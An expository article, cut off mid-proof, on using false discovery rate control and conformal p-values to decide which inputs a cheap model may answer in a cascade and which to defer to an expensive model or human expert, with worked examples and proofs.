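# False discovery rate control for deciding which inputs a cheap model may answer and which to defer

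## The deferral problem and the statistics it uses

False discovery rate control is a group of statistical methods for limiting the expected share of mistakes among the items a procedure selects. Statisticians developed it in the 1990s for studies that test many hypotheses at once, such as the screening of chemicals for new drugs, and it has since found a use in running AI systems. A cheap model can answer many inputs, but not all, as well as an expensive model or a person could, so an operator who wants the savings has to decide which of its answers to use. One way is to run a statistical test on each input and limit the expected share of bad answers among those that pass.

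### Cascades and confidence cutoffs

In a cascade, every input goes to the cheap model first, and a deferral rule then either keeps its output or passes the input to the expensive model, which may be a larger network or a human expert. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, credit FrugalGPT, a system that learns confidence thresholds over a range of commercial models, with making cascades popular for language models. They distinguish cascades from routers, which pick one model before running either. Routing therefore avoids the cost of running the cheap model on inputs that go to the expensive one.

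A cascade runs the cheap model on every input, so it saves money only if it defers few enough of them. If the cheap model costs $c_1$ per input and the expensive one $c_2$, the average cost is $c_1$ plus $c_2$ times the share of inputs deferred. In *Conformal Cascade*, Dou, Lian and Li (2026) give an example where $c_1 = 1$, $c_2 = 2.7$ and the cheap model answers 80% of inputs. The average cost is then 1.54, which is 43% less than sending everything to the expensive model. If the cheap model answers less than $c_1/c_2$ of the inputs, here 37%, the cascade costs more than using the expensive model alone. This break-even share is higher when the deferral rule needs several answers from the cheap model to judge its confidence. Pishehvar and colleagues calculate that with ten samples per input and a tenth of inputs deferred, an expensive call must cost more than 11 times a cheap one before the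 cascade saves anything.

The usual deferral rule keeps the cheap model's answer if its confidence exceeds a threshold. A classifier's confidence is normally its largest class probability. Language models offer other signals, including the agreement between repeated samples and a confidence figure that the model writes out. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) uses a typical method to set the threshold for such a figure. The study tried every cutoff from 0.01 to 0.99 on decisions that both models had already scored, and looked for the cheapest cutoff whose kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, stayed within 0.02 of the large model's.

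Confidence cutoffs often work well. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) explains why they do and when they fail. The rule with the best trade-off between accuracy and cost defers an input when the expensive model's chance of being right exceeds the cheap model's by more than the cost of the call. A confidence cutoff uses only the cheap model's chance. It loses nothing if the expensive model is equally reliable on every input, but it can perform badly if that model is a specialist, because the cascade then defers hard inputs on which the specialist does even worse.

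But ranking inputs well does not determine the error rate among the answers the cheap model keeps. Dou and colleagues point out that no formula converts an operator's promise of at most 5% wrong answers into a confidence threshold, because the realized error depends on the unknown joint distribution of inputs, confidences and correctness. Suppose two kinds of question clear a cutoff of 0.9, and the cheap model is right on 99% of the first kind and 80% of the second. If 90% of the kept questions are of the first kind, 2.9% of the kept answers are wrong. If the two kinds are equally common, 10.5% are wrong, even though the model and cutoff are the same.

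An operator can measure the error on labeled data and move the threshold until the error is acceptable. The measured error is only an estimate, and it tends to be somewhat too low if the same data were used to pick the best of many thresholds. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a threshold tuned on 78 items left accuracy 17 points short on the test items, which were harder. For some signals, tuning a threshold doesn't help because the signal doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that token entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, was equally close to zero for right and wrong answers.

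### One test and many

Hypothesis testing attaches an error rate to a yes-or-no decision. The tester starts with a null hypothesis, a default claim to be rejected only on evidence, and computes a p-value. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) informally defines this as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a data summary at least as extreme as the one observed. A small p-value means that the data fit the null hypothesis poorly. A p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, its chance of being at or below $t$ is at most $t$, for every level $t$. With a valid p-value, a tester who rejects whenever $p \le 0.05$ will reject a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

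The statement also warns against reading a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, a mistake that is easy to make in a cascade. If the null hypothesis is that the cheap model's output is unacceptable, a p-value of 0.03 means that an unacceptable output would look this good at most 3% of the time. It does not mean that this particular output has a 3% chance of being bad, because that chance also depends on how common bad outputs are.

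Repeating the test also raises the chance of at least one false rejection. If all the null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, $m$ tests at level $\alpha$ produce at least one false rejection with probability $1 - (1-\alpha)^m$. Sargsyan (2025) notes in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* that at the 5% level this probability exceeds 64% for twenty tests and 99% for a hundred.

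A cascade may test thousands of inputs a day, so some false rejections are certain. The operator cares about the share of kept outputs that are false rejections, which the 5% level does not determine. If the cheap model gets 800 of 1,000 inputs wrong and the test detects half of the acceptable outputs, testing at the 5% level keeps about 40 bad outputs and 100 good ones, so about 29% of the kept outputs are bad.

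The older remedy is to control the family-wise error rate, the probability of making any false rejection. The Bonferroni correction does this by testing each of the $m$ hypotheses at level $\alpha/m$. It works whether or not the tests are independent, but it is very strict. For 1,000 inputs and a 5% family-wise rate, each input would need a p-value of 0.00005 or less. A cascade using this threshold would defer nearly everything to avoid even one bad answer in the batch, a standard the expensive model probably could not meet either.

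### The false discovery rate

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a different target. They argued that in many problems a few false rejections do little harm if they sit among many correct ones, so that the quantity to limit is the proportion of errors among the rejections. Let $R$ be the number of hypotheses that the procedure rejects and $V$ the number of those whose null hypothesis was in fact true. The false discovery proportion, or FDP, is $V/R$, counted as zero if the procedure rejects nothing. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is its expected value:

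$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

The FDR is never larger than the family-wise error rate, so a procedure that controls only the FDR can reject more hypotheses. The two rates are equal when every null hypothesis is true, because any rejection then makes the FDP equal to one. In that case, a procedure can hold the FDR at 5% only by rejecting nothing at least 95% of the time. Benjamini and Hochberg did not define their rate as the average FDP over only the occasions when something is rejected, because that average is always one when every null hypothesis is true, and no procedure could lower it.

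Their rule, now known as the Benjamini–Hochberg or BH procedure, takes a target level $q$ and a batch of $m$ p-values. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and write $p_{(i)}$ for the $i$-th. Compare each with its own limit, $q/m$ for the smallest, $2q/m$ for the next, and so on up to $q$ for the largest. Find the last one that meets its limit,

$$k = \max\left\{\, i : p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q \,\right\},$$

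and reject the hypotheses with the $k$ smallest p-values, including any that missed their own limits along the way. If no p-value meets its limit, reject nothing.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated the rule with a trial that compared two heart-attack treatments on 15 outcomes. The five smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0095 and 0.0201. Bonferroni at 5% uses a threshold of 0.05/15, or 0.0033, and rejects three hypotheses. Under BH, the fourth p-value, which concerned mortality, is below its threshold of 4 × 0.05/15, or 0.013. The fifth exceeds its threshold of 0.017, and all the later ones exceed theirs, so BH rejects four hypotheses.

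BH also amounts to limiting an estimate of the FDP. A cutoff at $t$ would produce at most about $mt$ false rejections on average, even if every null hypothesis were true. Dividing $mt$ by the number of p-values at or below $t$ gives a cautious estimate of the FDP, and BH picks the cutoff that rejects the most hypotheses while this estimate stays within $q$. The cutoff therefore depends on all the p-values in the batch. The mortality p-value of 0.0095 passed because three others were smaller; had those three been large, its limit would have been 0.0033 and it would have failed. In a cascade, the same input with the same p-value may be kept in one batch and deferred in another.

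Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the rule holds the FDR at or below $q$ when the test statistics are independent. The p-values in a cascade are dependent because they all come from comparisons with the same past data. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, proved FDR control for such p-values.

### Calibration data, exchangeability and split conformal prediction

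Those past data, called the calibration data, are inputs that were not used in training and for which somebody has already established whether the cheap model's output was acceptable. They must be separate from the training data because a model usually looks better on its training examples than on new ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) suggests a moderate number of calibration inputs, such as 500. In a cascade, each calibration input has a reference label, which records whether the cheap model's output was acceptable, and a score, which is a number that predicts the label and that the system can compute without knowing it. A new input has a score but no label.

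Calibration data can stand in for new inputs only if the two are suitably alike, and the usual assumption is that they are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if reordering it in any way leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are not independent. If a new score is exchangeable with 499 calibration scores and there are no ties, it is equally likely to take any of the 500 ranks, so it has exactly a 5% chance of being among the 25 highest. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model, but it fails if the new inputs come from a different mix of users or if the cheap model has changed since the calibration run.

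Split conformal prediction is the best-known use of this fact. It turns a model's single answer into a prediction set, a set of candidate answers that contains the true one with a stated probability. It is called "split" because the calibration data are kept separate from the training data. The user first chooses a function that measures how badly a candidate answer fits an input, such as one minus the probability the model gives that answer. The user then computes this misfit for the true answer in each of the $n$ calibration cases, sorts the results from smallest to largest, and takes the value in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. With 500 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is the 451st smallest. The prediction set for a new input contains every candidate whose misfit is no larger than this value. By the rank argument, the set contains the true answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$.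 This guarantee holds even with a poor misfit function, but the sets are then too large to be useful.

Dou and colleagues build a deferral rule directly on these sets by keeping an input when its set contains a single answer. They prove that the probability that an input is both kept and answered wrongly at a given stage is at most $\alpha$. This probability is measured over all inputs, so the error rate among kept answers can be higher. If a cascade keeps a fifth of its inputs, and 5% of all inputs are both kept and wrong, then a quarter of the kept answers are wrong. A tighter bound on the cascade's error requires assuming that coverage still holds after selection, which split conformal prediction alone does not guarantee.

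Jin and Candès show that a coverage guarantee can fail badly on a selected subset. They took a set of molecules of which only 3% were active against an HIV target, built 90% prediction sets, and selected the molecules whose set contained only "active". Coverage over all the molecules was almost exactly 90%, but about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. Roughly nine in ten of the prediction sets contained both possible answers, so they could not be wrong, and this kept average coverage high despite the errors in the rest. Even at 99% coverage, more than 35% of the selected molecules were inactive.

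### One input, one hypothesis

The solution is to test the selection itself. *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (Huang, Park and colleagues, 2025) does this for a small model on a device backed by a large one in the cloud. For each input, the null hypothesis is that the small model's output fails the requirement. Each term in multiple testing then has a counterpart in cascades.

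| Multiple testing | Cascade |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | One input |
| True null hypothesis | The cheap output is not acceptable |
| Rejection | The cascade keeps the input and uses the cheap output |
| No rejection | The cascade defers the input to the expensive model |
| False rejection | A kept input with an unacceptable output |
| False discovery proportion | The share of kept inputs in a batch whose outputs are unacceptable |
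| Power | The expected share of acceptable outputs that the cascade keeps |

As Jin and Candès stress, the null hypothesis here concerns the outcome for one randomly drawn case, so whether it is true depends on chance. Usually a null hypothesis concerns a fixed quantity, such as the average effect of a drug in a medical trial. The p-value must account for this extra randomness, so it is calculated by ranking the new input's score against the calibration scores.

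The test is also asymmetric by design. It defers an input unless there is enough evidence that the cheap model answered it correctly, so a deferred input is not necessarily one that the model got wrong. Deferring every input would bring the false discovery rate to zero but save no money, so a procedure should be judged on its power as well as its error rate.

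## Defining an acceptable output and choosing which error to limit

An operator first has to decide what counts as an acceptable output and which error to limit. These choices determine what the final guarantee means.

### What counts as acceptable

In *Conformal Alignment* (2024), Gui, Jin and Ren define the criterion as a function that scores a model's output using reference material, such as a radiologist's report on the same X-ray. The output is acceptable if its score exceeds a cutoff. The operator must set the cutoff in advance, because loosening it after seeing which outputs the procedure kept would void the guarantee. The cutoff can differ between inputs. When Jin and Candès screened drug-protein pairs, they required each pair to bind more strongly than a set percentage of the training pairs for the same protein.

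The most direct criterion is correctness against a known answer. When a program can check the output, as with the final answer to a math problem or code that has to pass tests, reference labels take almost no additional work once someone has written the answer key or the tests. Such checks miss errors that the key or tests don't cover, such as faulty reasoning behind a right answer or a security hole in code that passes.

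Free text is harder to judge because a correct answer can take many forms, so the program needs some measure of similarity to a reference answer. For trivia questions, Gui and colleagues used ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and counted any answer scoring at least 0.3 as acceptable.

One question asked where Sally Bowles works in the 1972 film *Cabaret*. The reference answer was "KitKat" and the model wrote "Kit Kat Klub". The two share no whole word, so the answer counted as wrong. Its score was high enough for the procedure to keep it, so it also counted as a false discovery. A wrong answer can just as easily count as correct. "Treaty of Ghent" would match "Treaty of Paris" because they share two of their three words.

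Gui and colleagues judged X-ray reports with CheXbert, a program that reduces a report to 14 yes-or-no findings. A generated report was acceptable if at least 12 findings matched the radiologist's report, so it could pass despite missing a real finding. They acknowledge that CheXbert and human judges can disagree, and suggest using human verdicts instead. When CheXbert is used, a 5% limit on unacceptable reports means that on average at most 5% fail the 12-of-14 test, though a doctor might reject more.

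Having a person approve outputs avoids the proxy, but someone must then review every calibration input. Gui and colleagues found that a moderate number of reference cases, about 500, was enough for good power. They used 70% of these to build the score and the remaining 150 for calibration. Reviewers can still miss errors, and two reviewers may apply different standards.

The third criterion is agreement with the expensive model. Each reference label requires one call to that model and no human time, though free-text answers again need a rule for deciding when two of them agree. This criterion suits an operator whose alternative is to run the expensive model on everything. It doesn't detect errors that both models make, and it counts the cheap model as wrong when it is right and the expensive model is wrong. The operator should also draw the calibration inputs at random. Deferred inputs already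 have answers from the expensive model, but their scores are low and they don't represent the rest.

All three criteria give a yes or no, so they don't measure how bad an unacceptable output is. Jin and Candès note that counting errors makes less sense when some are far more serious than others. One remedy is to define the criterion around the serious errors, for example by calling a medical summary unacceptable only if it contains a mistake that could change treatment.

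### Why the cheap model bears the burden of proof

Whichever criterion the operator picks, the null hypothesis is that the cheap model's output fails it. This is because a test directly limits only false rejections, and the error to limit here is keeping a bad output. The test does not limit the opposite error, deferring a good output, which wastes a call to the expensive model. Gui and colleagues defend this priority for uses such as medical decisions, where acting on a bad output can do grave harm.

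If the operator reversed the hypotheses and deferred an input only on evidence that the cheap output was bad, the procedure would limit the share of deferrals that were unnecessary because the cheap model had answered well. A score that poorly separates good outputs from bad ones would then provide little evidence against any output, so the cascade would keep nearly everything, including the bad answers. Under the original null hypothesis, that the cheap output is bad, either a poor score or an often-wrong cheap model leads to more deferral.

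Which error to limit depends on which action nobody will review. Jin and Candès discuss a company that screens job applicants with a model. If the company wants to avoid wasted interviews, it should require evidence that an applicant is qualified before offering an interview. If it worries about rejecting qualified people unseen, it should require evidence that an applicant is unqualified before rejecting them. The false discovery rate is then the share of qualified people among those rejected. In a cascade, the unreviewed action is keeping the cheap model's output.

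### Four ways to count errors

In a batch of $m$ inputs, the cascade keeps the cheap model's outputs for $R$, of which $V$ are unacceptable, and defers the rest to the expensive model, which gets $W$ wrong. Suppose the batch has 1,000 inputs. The cascade keeps 100 outputs, 40 of which are wrong, and defers the other 900 inputs, all of which the expensive model answers correctly.

| Error measure | Definition | In the example |
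|---|---|---|
| Overall error | $(V+W)/m$ | 4% |
| False discovery rate | Expected value of $V/\max(R,1)$ | This batch has an FDP of 40% |
| Selective error rate | Probability that an output is unacceptable, given that a fixed rule keeps the input | About 40%, if the batch is typical |
| Family-wise error rate | Probability that $V \ge 1$ | This batch counts as a failure |

If the expensive model makes no mistakes, the overall error equals the share of inputs the cheap model answers times the FDP, here 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. A 5% limit on the overall error therefore allows half of the cheap model's answers to be wrong if it answers a tenth of the inputs, and all of them to be wrong if it answers a twentieth.

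The selective error rate comes from research on selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer. Gui and colleagues write it as $\mathbb{E}[V]/\mathbb{E}[R]$, which statisticians call the marginal false discovery rate. For a fixed rule and independent inputs, every kept output has the same chance $s$ of being bad, and $s$ is the selective error rate. The FDR is $s$ times the probability of keeping at least one output, so the two rates are almost equal in large batches.

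The FDR and the marginal rate can differ widely when batches vary. Suppose a cascade keeps 10 inputs and gets 5 wrong on half of all days, and keeps 990 and gets 10 wrong on the other half. The FDR gives each day's batch equal weight, so it is the average of 50% and 1%, or about 25.5%. The marginal rate gives each kept output equal weight, so it is 15 errors in 1,000 outputs, or 1.5%. An operator who answers to a different client for each batch has reason to prefer the FDR, while one who runs a fixed rule on a continuous stream will find the marginal rate more natural. If every output is bad, the marginal rate equals one for any rule that ever keeps an input, a drawback it shares with the conditional average that Benjamini and Hochberg rejected.

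Controlling the family-wise error rate suits a small number of decisions where a single mistake would be intolerable, such as irreversible payments. For large batches, it requires a lot of calibration data. With $n$ calibration inputs, a conformal p-value in its usual form cannot fall below $1/(n+1)$, so meeting the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00005 for 1,000 inputs requires at least 19,999 calibration inputs. In simulations by Jin and Candès, the Bonferroni correction found almost none of the cases worth selecting.

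### The dispute over overall error

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) introduced PAC labeling, the main proposal for limiting overall error. The method starts with a fixed set of $n$ unlabeled items, a cheap model's label for each, and a number $U_i$ that measures the model's uncertainty about item $i$. Experts label every item whose uncertainty reaches some threshold, and their labels count as correct by definition. The task is to set the threshold as high as possible while keeping overall error within the limit.

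If experts labeled only the items with uncertainty above $u$, the error of the whole dataset would be

$$L(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\hat Y_i \ne Y_i,\; U_i \le u\},$$

where $\hat Y_i$ is the cheap label and $Y_i$ the expert's. To estimate this, the procedure sends a random sample of items to the experts and computes an upper confidence bound on $L(u)$ for every candidate $u$. It then finds the lowest uncertainty at which the bound exceeds the tolerance $\epsilon$, and the experts label everything from there up. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the finished dataset has an error of at most $\epsilon$.

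Checking many thresholds needs no Bonferroni-style correction, because $L(u)$ never falls as $u$ rises. Let $u^*$ be the lowest uncertainty at which the true error exceeds $\epsilon$. The procedure can fail only by passing $u^*$. It does so only if the confidence bound at $u^*$ is too low, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$.

This guarantee is in some ways stronger than FDR control. It holds with high probability for the dataset at hand, whereas the FDR is an average over many batches. It also treats the items as fixed, so it doesn't require them to resemble past data. But it requires experts to label a random sample of the dataset itself.

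Candès and colleagues tested the method with $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ both at 5%, using labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The method saved 14% of the expert labels for the political bias of news articles, 18% for misinformation and 28% for headlines' stance on global warming. Using GPT-4o's labels alone would have produced error rates of 38%, 19% and 25%.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, object that correct expert labels can offset bad AI labels in the overall error rate. Their alternative, Conformal Labeling, tests each AI label and limits the FDR among those it keeps. A fixed cutoff that Candès and colleagues tested for comparison illustrates the problem. It kept every GPT-4o label with a stated uncertainty below 10%. On the news articles, it kept 17.8% of the labels and the error of the whole dataset was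 2.95%, well under 5%, but about one in six of the kept labels was wrong (2.95/17.8).

Huang and colleagues also ran PAC labeling with a 10% tolerance and measured the error among the AI labels alone. It was 12.9% or 18.5% on ImageNet, a set of photographs, and 6.9% or 11.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, depending on $\alpha$. They call the comparison informal because PAC labeling is not designed to limit this error. It limits the error over all labels, which is close to the error among the AI labels when the cheap model answers most inputs. The gap grows as the model answers fewer.

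The right target depends on how the outputs are used. Overall error suits a user who takes the whole dataset, for instance to train a classifier, and cares about the average quality of its labels. In the example of 1,000 inputs, 4% of that user's labels are wrong. Even then, the errors all fall on inputs where the cheap model was confident, so they may share a bias, unlike random errors. The FDR is the better target if people rely on the kept outputs one at a time, or if someone uses the AI labels apart from the rest of the dataset. The 100 people who received the cheap model's answers faced a 40% error rate, which the good answers given to the other 900 did not reduce.

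Both measures depend on the mix of inputs. Adding 1,000 hard inputs that the cascade defers and the expensive model answers correctly would halve the overall error to 2%, but the FDP would stay at 40% because the kept outputs would not change. Adding 700 easy inputs that the cheap model answers correctly would instead lower the FDP to 5%, although the same 40 errors would remain.

The FDR also doesn't count errors made after deferral. If the expensive model got 90 of the 900 deferred inputs wrong, the overall error would rise to 13% and the FDP would not change. Overall error is therefore the natural target when several fallible models answer inputs. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) limits overall error while dividing inputs among a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a person whose labels count as correct. Two thresholds on one uncertainty score determine which of the three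 answers, and mistakes by either model count toward the same limit. On the MATH-500 math problems, the method cut the cost of labeling by 78.5% compared with using people for everything, while keeping the error below 5%. An operator who needs both the full set of answers and the cheap model's answers to be reliable can set separate limits on overall error and the FDR.

### Why coverage does not carry over to kept inputs

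A prediction set's coverage is also an average over all inputs, so it has the same weakness as a limit on overall error. This is why, in the HIV drug screen, about 80% of the selected molecules could be inactive despite 90% coverage.

The share of false selections is high mostly because few molecules are active. Jin and Candès built the sets so that each contained either "active" alone or both possible answers. A set with both answers is never wrong, so every coverage failure is an inactive molecule whose set contains only "active", which is a false selection. Of 1,000 molecules, about 30 are active, and sets with 90% coverage fail for about 100. Even if the procedure selected all 30 active molecules, false selections would make up 100 of 130, or 77%. At 99% coverage there are about 10 failures, so the false share is at least 10 in 40, or 25%. The actual share was higher, at more than 35%,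 because the model did not find every active molecule.

More generally, if the sets fail on a share $\alpha$ of all inputs and a share $\pi$ of the inputs is worth selecting, the false share in this setup is at least about $\alpha/(\alpha+\pi)$. With $\pi$ at 3%, reducing the false share to 10% would require coverage of at least 99.7%. The exact level depends on how many active molecules the model finds, which the operator doesn't know in advance. The problem is worst when good outputs are rare, which in a cascade means that the cheap model can handle only a small part of the workload.

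Limiting the FDR directly avoids this problem, but it can result in very few selections. With a 10% target, Jin and Candès's procedure selected about 26 of roughly 8,000 test molecules and found 8% of the active ones. The false share of its selections averaged 9.6%. With a 50% target, it selected about 240 molecules and found 41% of the active ones.

A low target may also be too strict for a given cheap model. Jin and Candès show that, for a criterion with a constant cutoff, the FDR is roughly the average probability that a selected case is bad given its features. If every input has more than a 5% chance of a bad output, a procedure can meet a 5% target only by sometimes keeping nothing.

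## From scores to a set of kept inputs

Conformal selection is a procedure for deciding which inputs to keep once an operator has defined an acceptable output and set a target FDR level $q$. Jin and Candès designed it to pick drug candidates and job applicants, and Gui and colleagues adapted it to the outputs of language and vision models as Conformal Alignment. The procedure takes past inputs with reference labels, a batch of new inputs without them, and $q$.

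### Splitting, scoring and ranking

The operator first splits the labeled inputs at random into a training set and a calibration set, then uses the training set to fit a model that predicts whether the cheap model's output is acceptable. This predictor can use anything available without the reference label, such as the input itself or the cheap model's confidence, and its prediction is the score. The calibration set must not be used in the fitting. Otherwise, the predictor could partly memorize which calibration outputs were bad and score them too low, which would make bad outputs in the new batch look better by comparison.

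The operator then scores all the calibration inputs and all the new ones. The comparison uses the bad calibration inputs, meaning those for which the cheap model's output was unacceptable. For each new input, the operator counts how many of these scored at least as high. With $n$ calibration inputs in total, and $s$ for the score, the conformal p-value of new input $j$ is

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{bad calibration inputs } i \text{ with } s_i \ge s_j\}}{n+1}.$$

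A new input gets a small p-value if few bad calibration inputs scored as high. The numerator counts only bad calibration inputs, while the denominator counts all calibration inputs. The added 1 counts the new input as if its output were bad. Without it, an input that outscored every bad calibration input would get a p-value of zero. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021) points out that this can happen by luck even when the null hypothesis is true, so the uncorrected p-value is not valid.

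The last step applies the BH procedure to the $m$ p-values of the batch at level $q$ to decide which inputs to keep.

The direction of the inequality is worth checking when implementing the formula. *ACS* (Gui, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a later extension of the method, reverses it, which would give the most promising outputs the largest p-values.

Jin and Candès's own formula also covers numerical outcomes, such as how strongly a drug binds to its target. It compares how far each calibration outcome lay from its prediction with how far the required value lies from the prediction for the new case. The count can include acceptable calibration cases that fell well short of a high prediction, which makes the p-value larger than it needs to be. Jin and Candès recommend a "clipped" version that never counts acceptable cases. For a yes-or-no criterion, the clipped version is the same as the formula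 above, except in how it treats ties.

### A batch of ten inputs

Suppose the operator has 99 calibration inputs, ten new inputs and a target of 10%. The table lists the new inputs from the highest score to the lowest.

| New input | Bad calibration inputs scoring at least as high | p-value | BH limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Keep |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Keep |
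| 3 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Keep |
| 4 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Keep |
| 5 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.05 | Keep |
| 6 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 | Keep |
| 7 | 6 | 0.07 | 0.07 | Keep |
| 8 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.08 | Defer |
| 9 | 14 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Defer |
| 10 | 18 | 0.19 | 0.10 | Defer |

The seventh p-value is the last to meet its limit, so BH keeps seven inputs and defers three. Bonferroni would apply a limit of 0.10/10, or 0.01, to every p-value and keep two inputs. If one more bad calibration input had scored between the sixth and seventh new inputs, the seventh p-value would have been 0.08 and BH would have kept six.

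With 99 calibration inputs, p-values move in steps of 0.01 and cannot fall below 0.01. This matters more in large batches, where the BH limits start lower. Deng and Fu (2026) point out in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* that BH must keep either nothing or at least $m/(q(n+1))$ inputs, rounded up. That minimum is one in the batch of ten, but 100 in a batch of 1,000 with the same calibration set and target. If 99 of those 1,000 inputs outscored every bad calibration input and the other 901 scored very badly, BH would defer all 1,000.

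### The same rule as a screening process

There is another way to carry out the procedure, and it makes the FDR guarantee easier to prove. Put the calibration inputs and the new inputs into one list, ordered by score, and remove them one at a time from the bottom. At each point, let $R$ be the number of new inputs still in the list and $C$ the number of bad calibration inputs still in it. Estimate the FDP among the remaining new inputs as

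$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDP}} = \frac{m}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1+C}{R}.$$

Stop as soon as the estimate is at or below $q$, and keep the new inputs that remain.

The operator cannot see how many of the remaining new inputs have bad outputs, so they estimate that number from the bad calibration inputs. If the batch is about a tenth the size of the calibration set and comes from the same source, it should contain about a tenth as many bad outputs above any given score. The factor $m/(n+1)$ applies this scaling, and the added 1 makes the estimate slightly cautious.

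In the example, the factor is 10/100. When the lowest-scoring new input is next to be removed, all ten new inputs and 18 bad calibration inputs remain, so the estimate is 0.1 × 19/10, or 0.19. It falls to 0.1 × 15/9, or 0.167, when the ninth-highest is next, to 0.125 when the eighth is next, and to 0.1 × 7/7, or 0.10, when the seventh is next. This last estimate meets the target, so the process stops and keeps the same seven inputs.

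The two methods always keep the same inputs. When the new input with the $i$-th highest score is the next to be removed, the estimate equals $m\,p_{(i)}/i$. This is at most $q$ exactly when $p_{(i)} \le iq/m$, which is the BH condition. BH uses the largest $i$ that satisfies this condition, and removing inputs from the lowest score upward reaches that $i$ first.

Mary and Roquain use the screening form as a fast algorithm, since most of the computation is sorting $n+m$ scores. They add that the program needs to compute the estimate only at the new inputs. Removing calibration inputs can lower the estimate but never raise it, so between removing one new input and the next, the estimate is lowest just before the program removes the second.

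### Why these p-values are unusual

The usual guarantee for a p-value is a conditional statement: it limits false rejections given that the null hypothesis is true. Conformal p-values for a cascade need not satisfy it, because the features that determine an input's score also affect whether the cheap model gets it wrong. Jin and Candès prove a joint statement instead:

$$P(p_j \le t \text{ and output } j \text{ is unacceptable}) \le t.$$

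To see why it holds, we can list the new input with the $n$ calibration inputs, putting the bad ones first, from highest score to lowest, and the acceptable ones after them. By exchangeability, the new input is equally likely to be in any of the $n+1$ places. If its output is bad, its p-value is its place divided by $n+1$. With 99 calibration inputs, a new input can therefore be bad and have a p-value of 0.05 or less only if it is in one of the first five of the 100 places, which has a probability of 5%.

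The conditional probability can be much larger, because it equals the joint probability divided by the chance that an output is bad. Suppose the cheap model gets 20% of inputs wrong and the calibration set is large. The bad inputs then fill the first 20% of the list, and a quarter of them are in the first 5%. A quarter of all bad outputs will therefore have p-values of 0.05 or less, however good the score is, so an operator would be wrong to read a p-value of 0.05 as meaning that only one bad output in twenty looks this good.

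Jin and Candès give a counterexample with a numerical outcome. Let $X$ be a standard normal variable and let the outcome be $Y = -X + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an independent standard normal variable. The null hypothesis is $Y \le 0$, which is true half the time. Now rank cases by $X$, a perverse choice because a high $X$ makes the null hypothesis more likely. With unlimited calibration data, the p-value in this example is the share of all cases with a higher $X$, so it is at most 0.05 for the top 5% of cases. The null hypothesis is true for 97.5% of these. The joint probability is 0.04875, which respects the limit of 0.05. The conditional probability is 0.04875/0.5, or 0.0975, and Jin and Candès accordingly report that it exceeds 0.09. (Their footnote gives the score function as $y - x$, but the p-value and the result it reports follow from $-x$.)

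BH needs only the joint statement, not the conditional one. Its estimate of the FDP relies on a cutoff at $t$ producing at most $mt$ false rejections on average, and summing the joint statement over the $m$ inputs gives this bound.

The joint statement also wastes less of the error allowance. With ordinary p-values, only true null hypotheses can produce false rejections, so $mt$ overstates the expected number of false rejections whenever some nulls are false. BH then holds the FDR below $q$ times the share of true nulls, which may be far under the target. In a cascade, the conformal p-value already accounts for the share of bad outputs, because its denominator counts all the calibration inputs.

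### Proof that the FDR stays within the target

The joint statement covers one input at a time, with a cutoff fixed in advance. BH sets its cutoff from the data, so FDR control needs a further argument. *ACS* proves FDR control in the screening form by extending Mary and Roquain's proof for hypotheses that are fixed rather than random.

The proof assumes that the calibration and new inputs, paired with their labels, are jointly exchangeable, even though the new labels are unobserved. It also assumes that the score function depends only on the training data and that no two scores are equal. As Jin and Candès note, sampling without replacement is enough for exchangeability, so an operator with a backlog of inputs can label a random sample of it and use that sample as calibration data for the rest.

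Let $V$ be the number of bad outputs among the $R$ new inputs still in the list. The operator cannot observe $V$, but the proof can still refer to it. The true FDP among the remaining inputs is $V/R$, which factors as

$$\frac{V}{R} = \left[\frac{m}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1+C}{R}\right]\cdot\frac{n+1}{m}\cdot\frac{V}{1+C}.$$

The bracket contains the estimated FDP, which is at most $q$ when the process stops. Taking expected values at that moment gives

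$$\mathrm{FDR} \le q\cdot\frac{n+1}{m}\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{1+C}\right].$$

If the new inputs run out before the estimate reaches $q$, the procedure keeps nothing and the FDP is zero. The proof is therefore complete if the expected value of $V/(1+C)$ at the stopping point is at most $m/(n+1)$.

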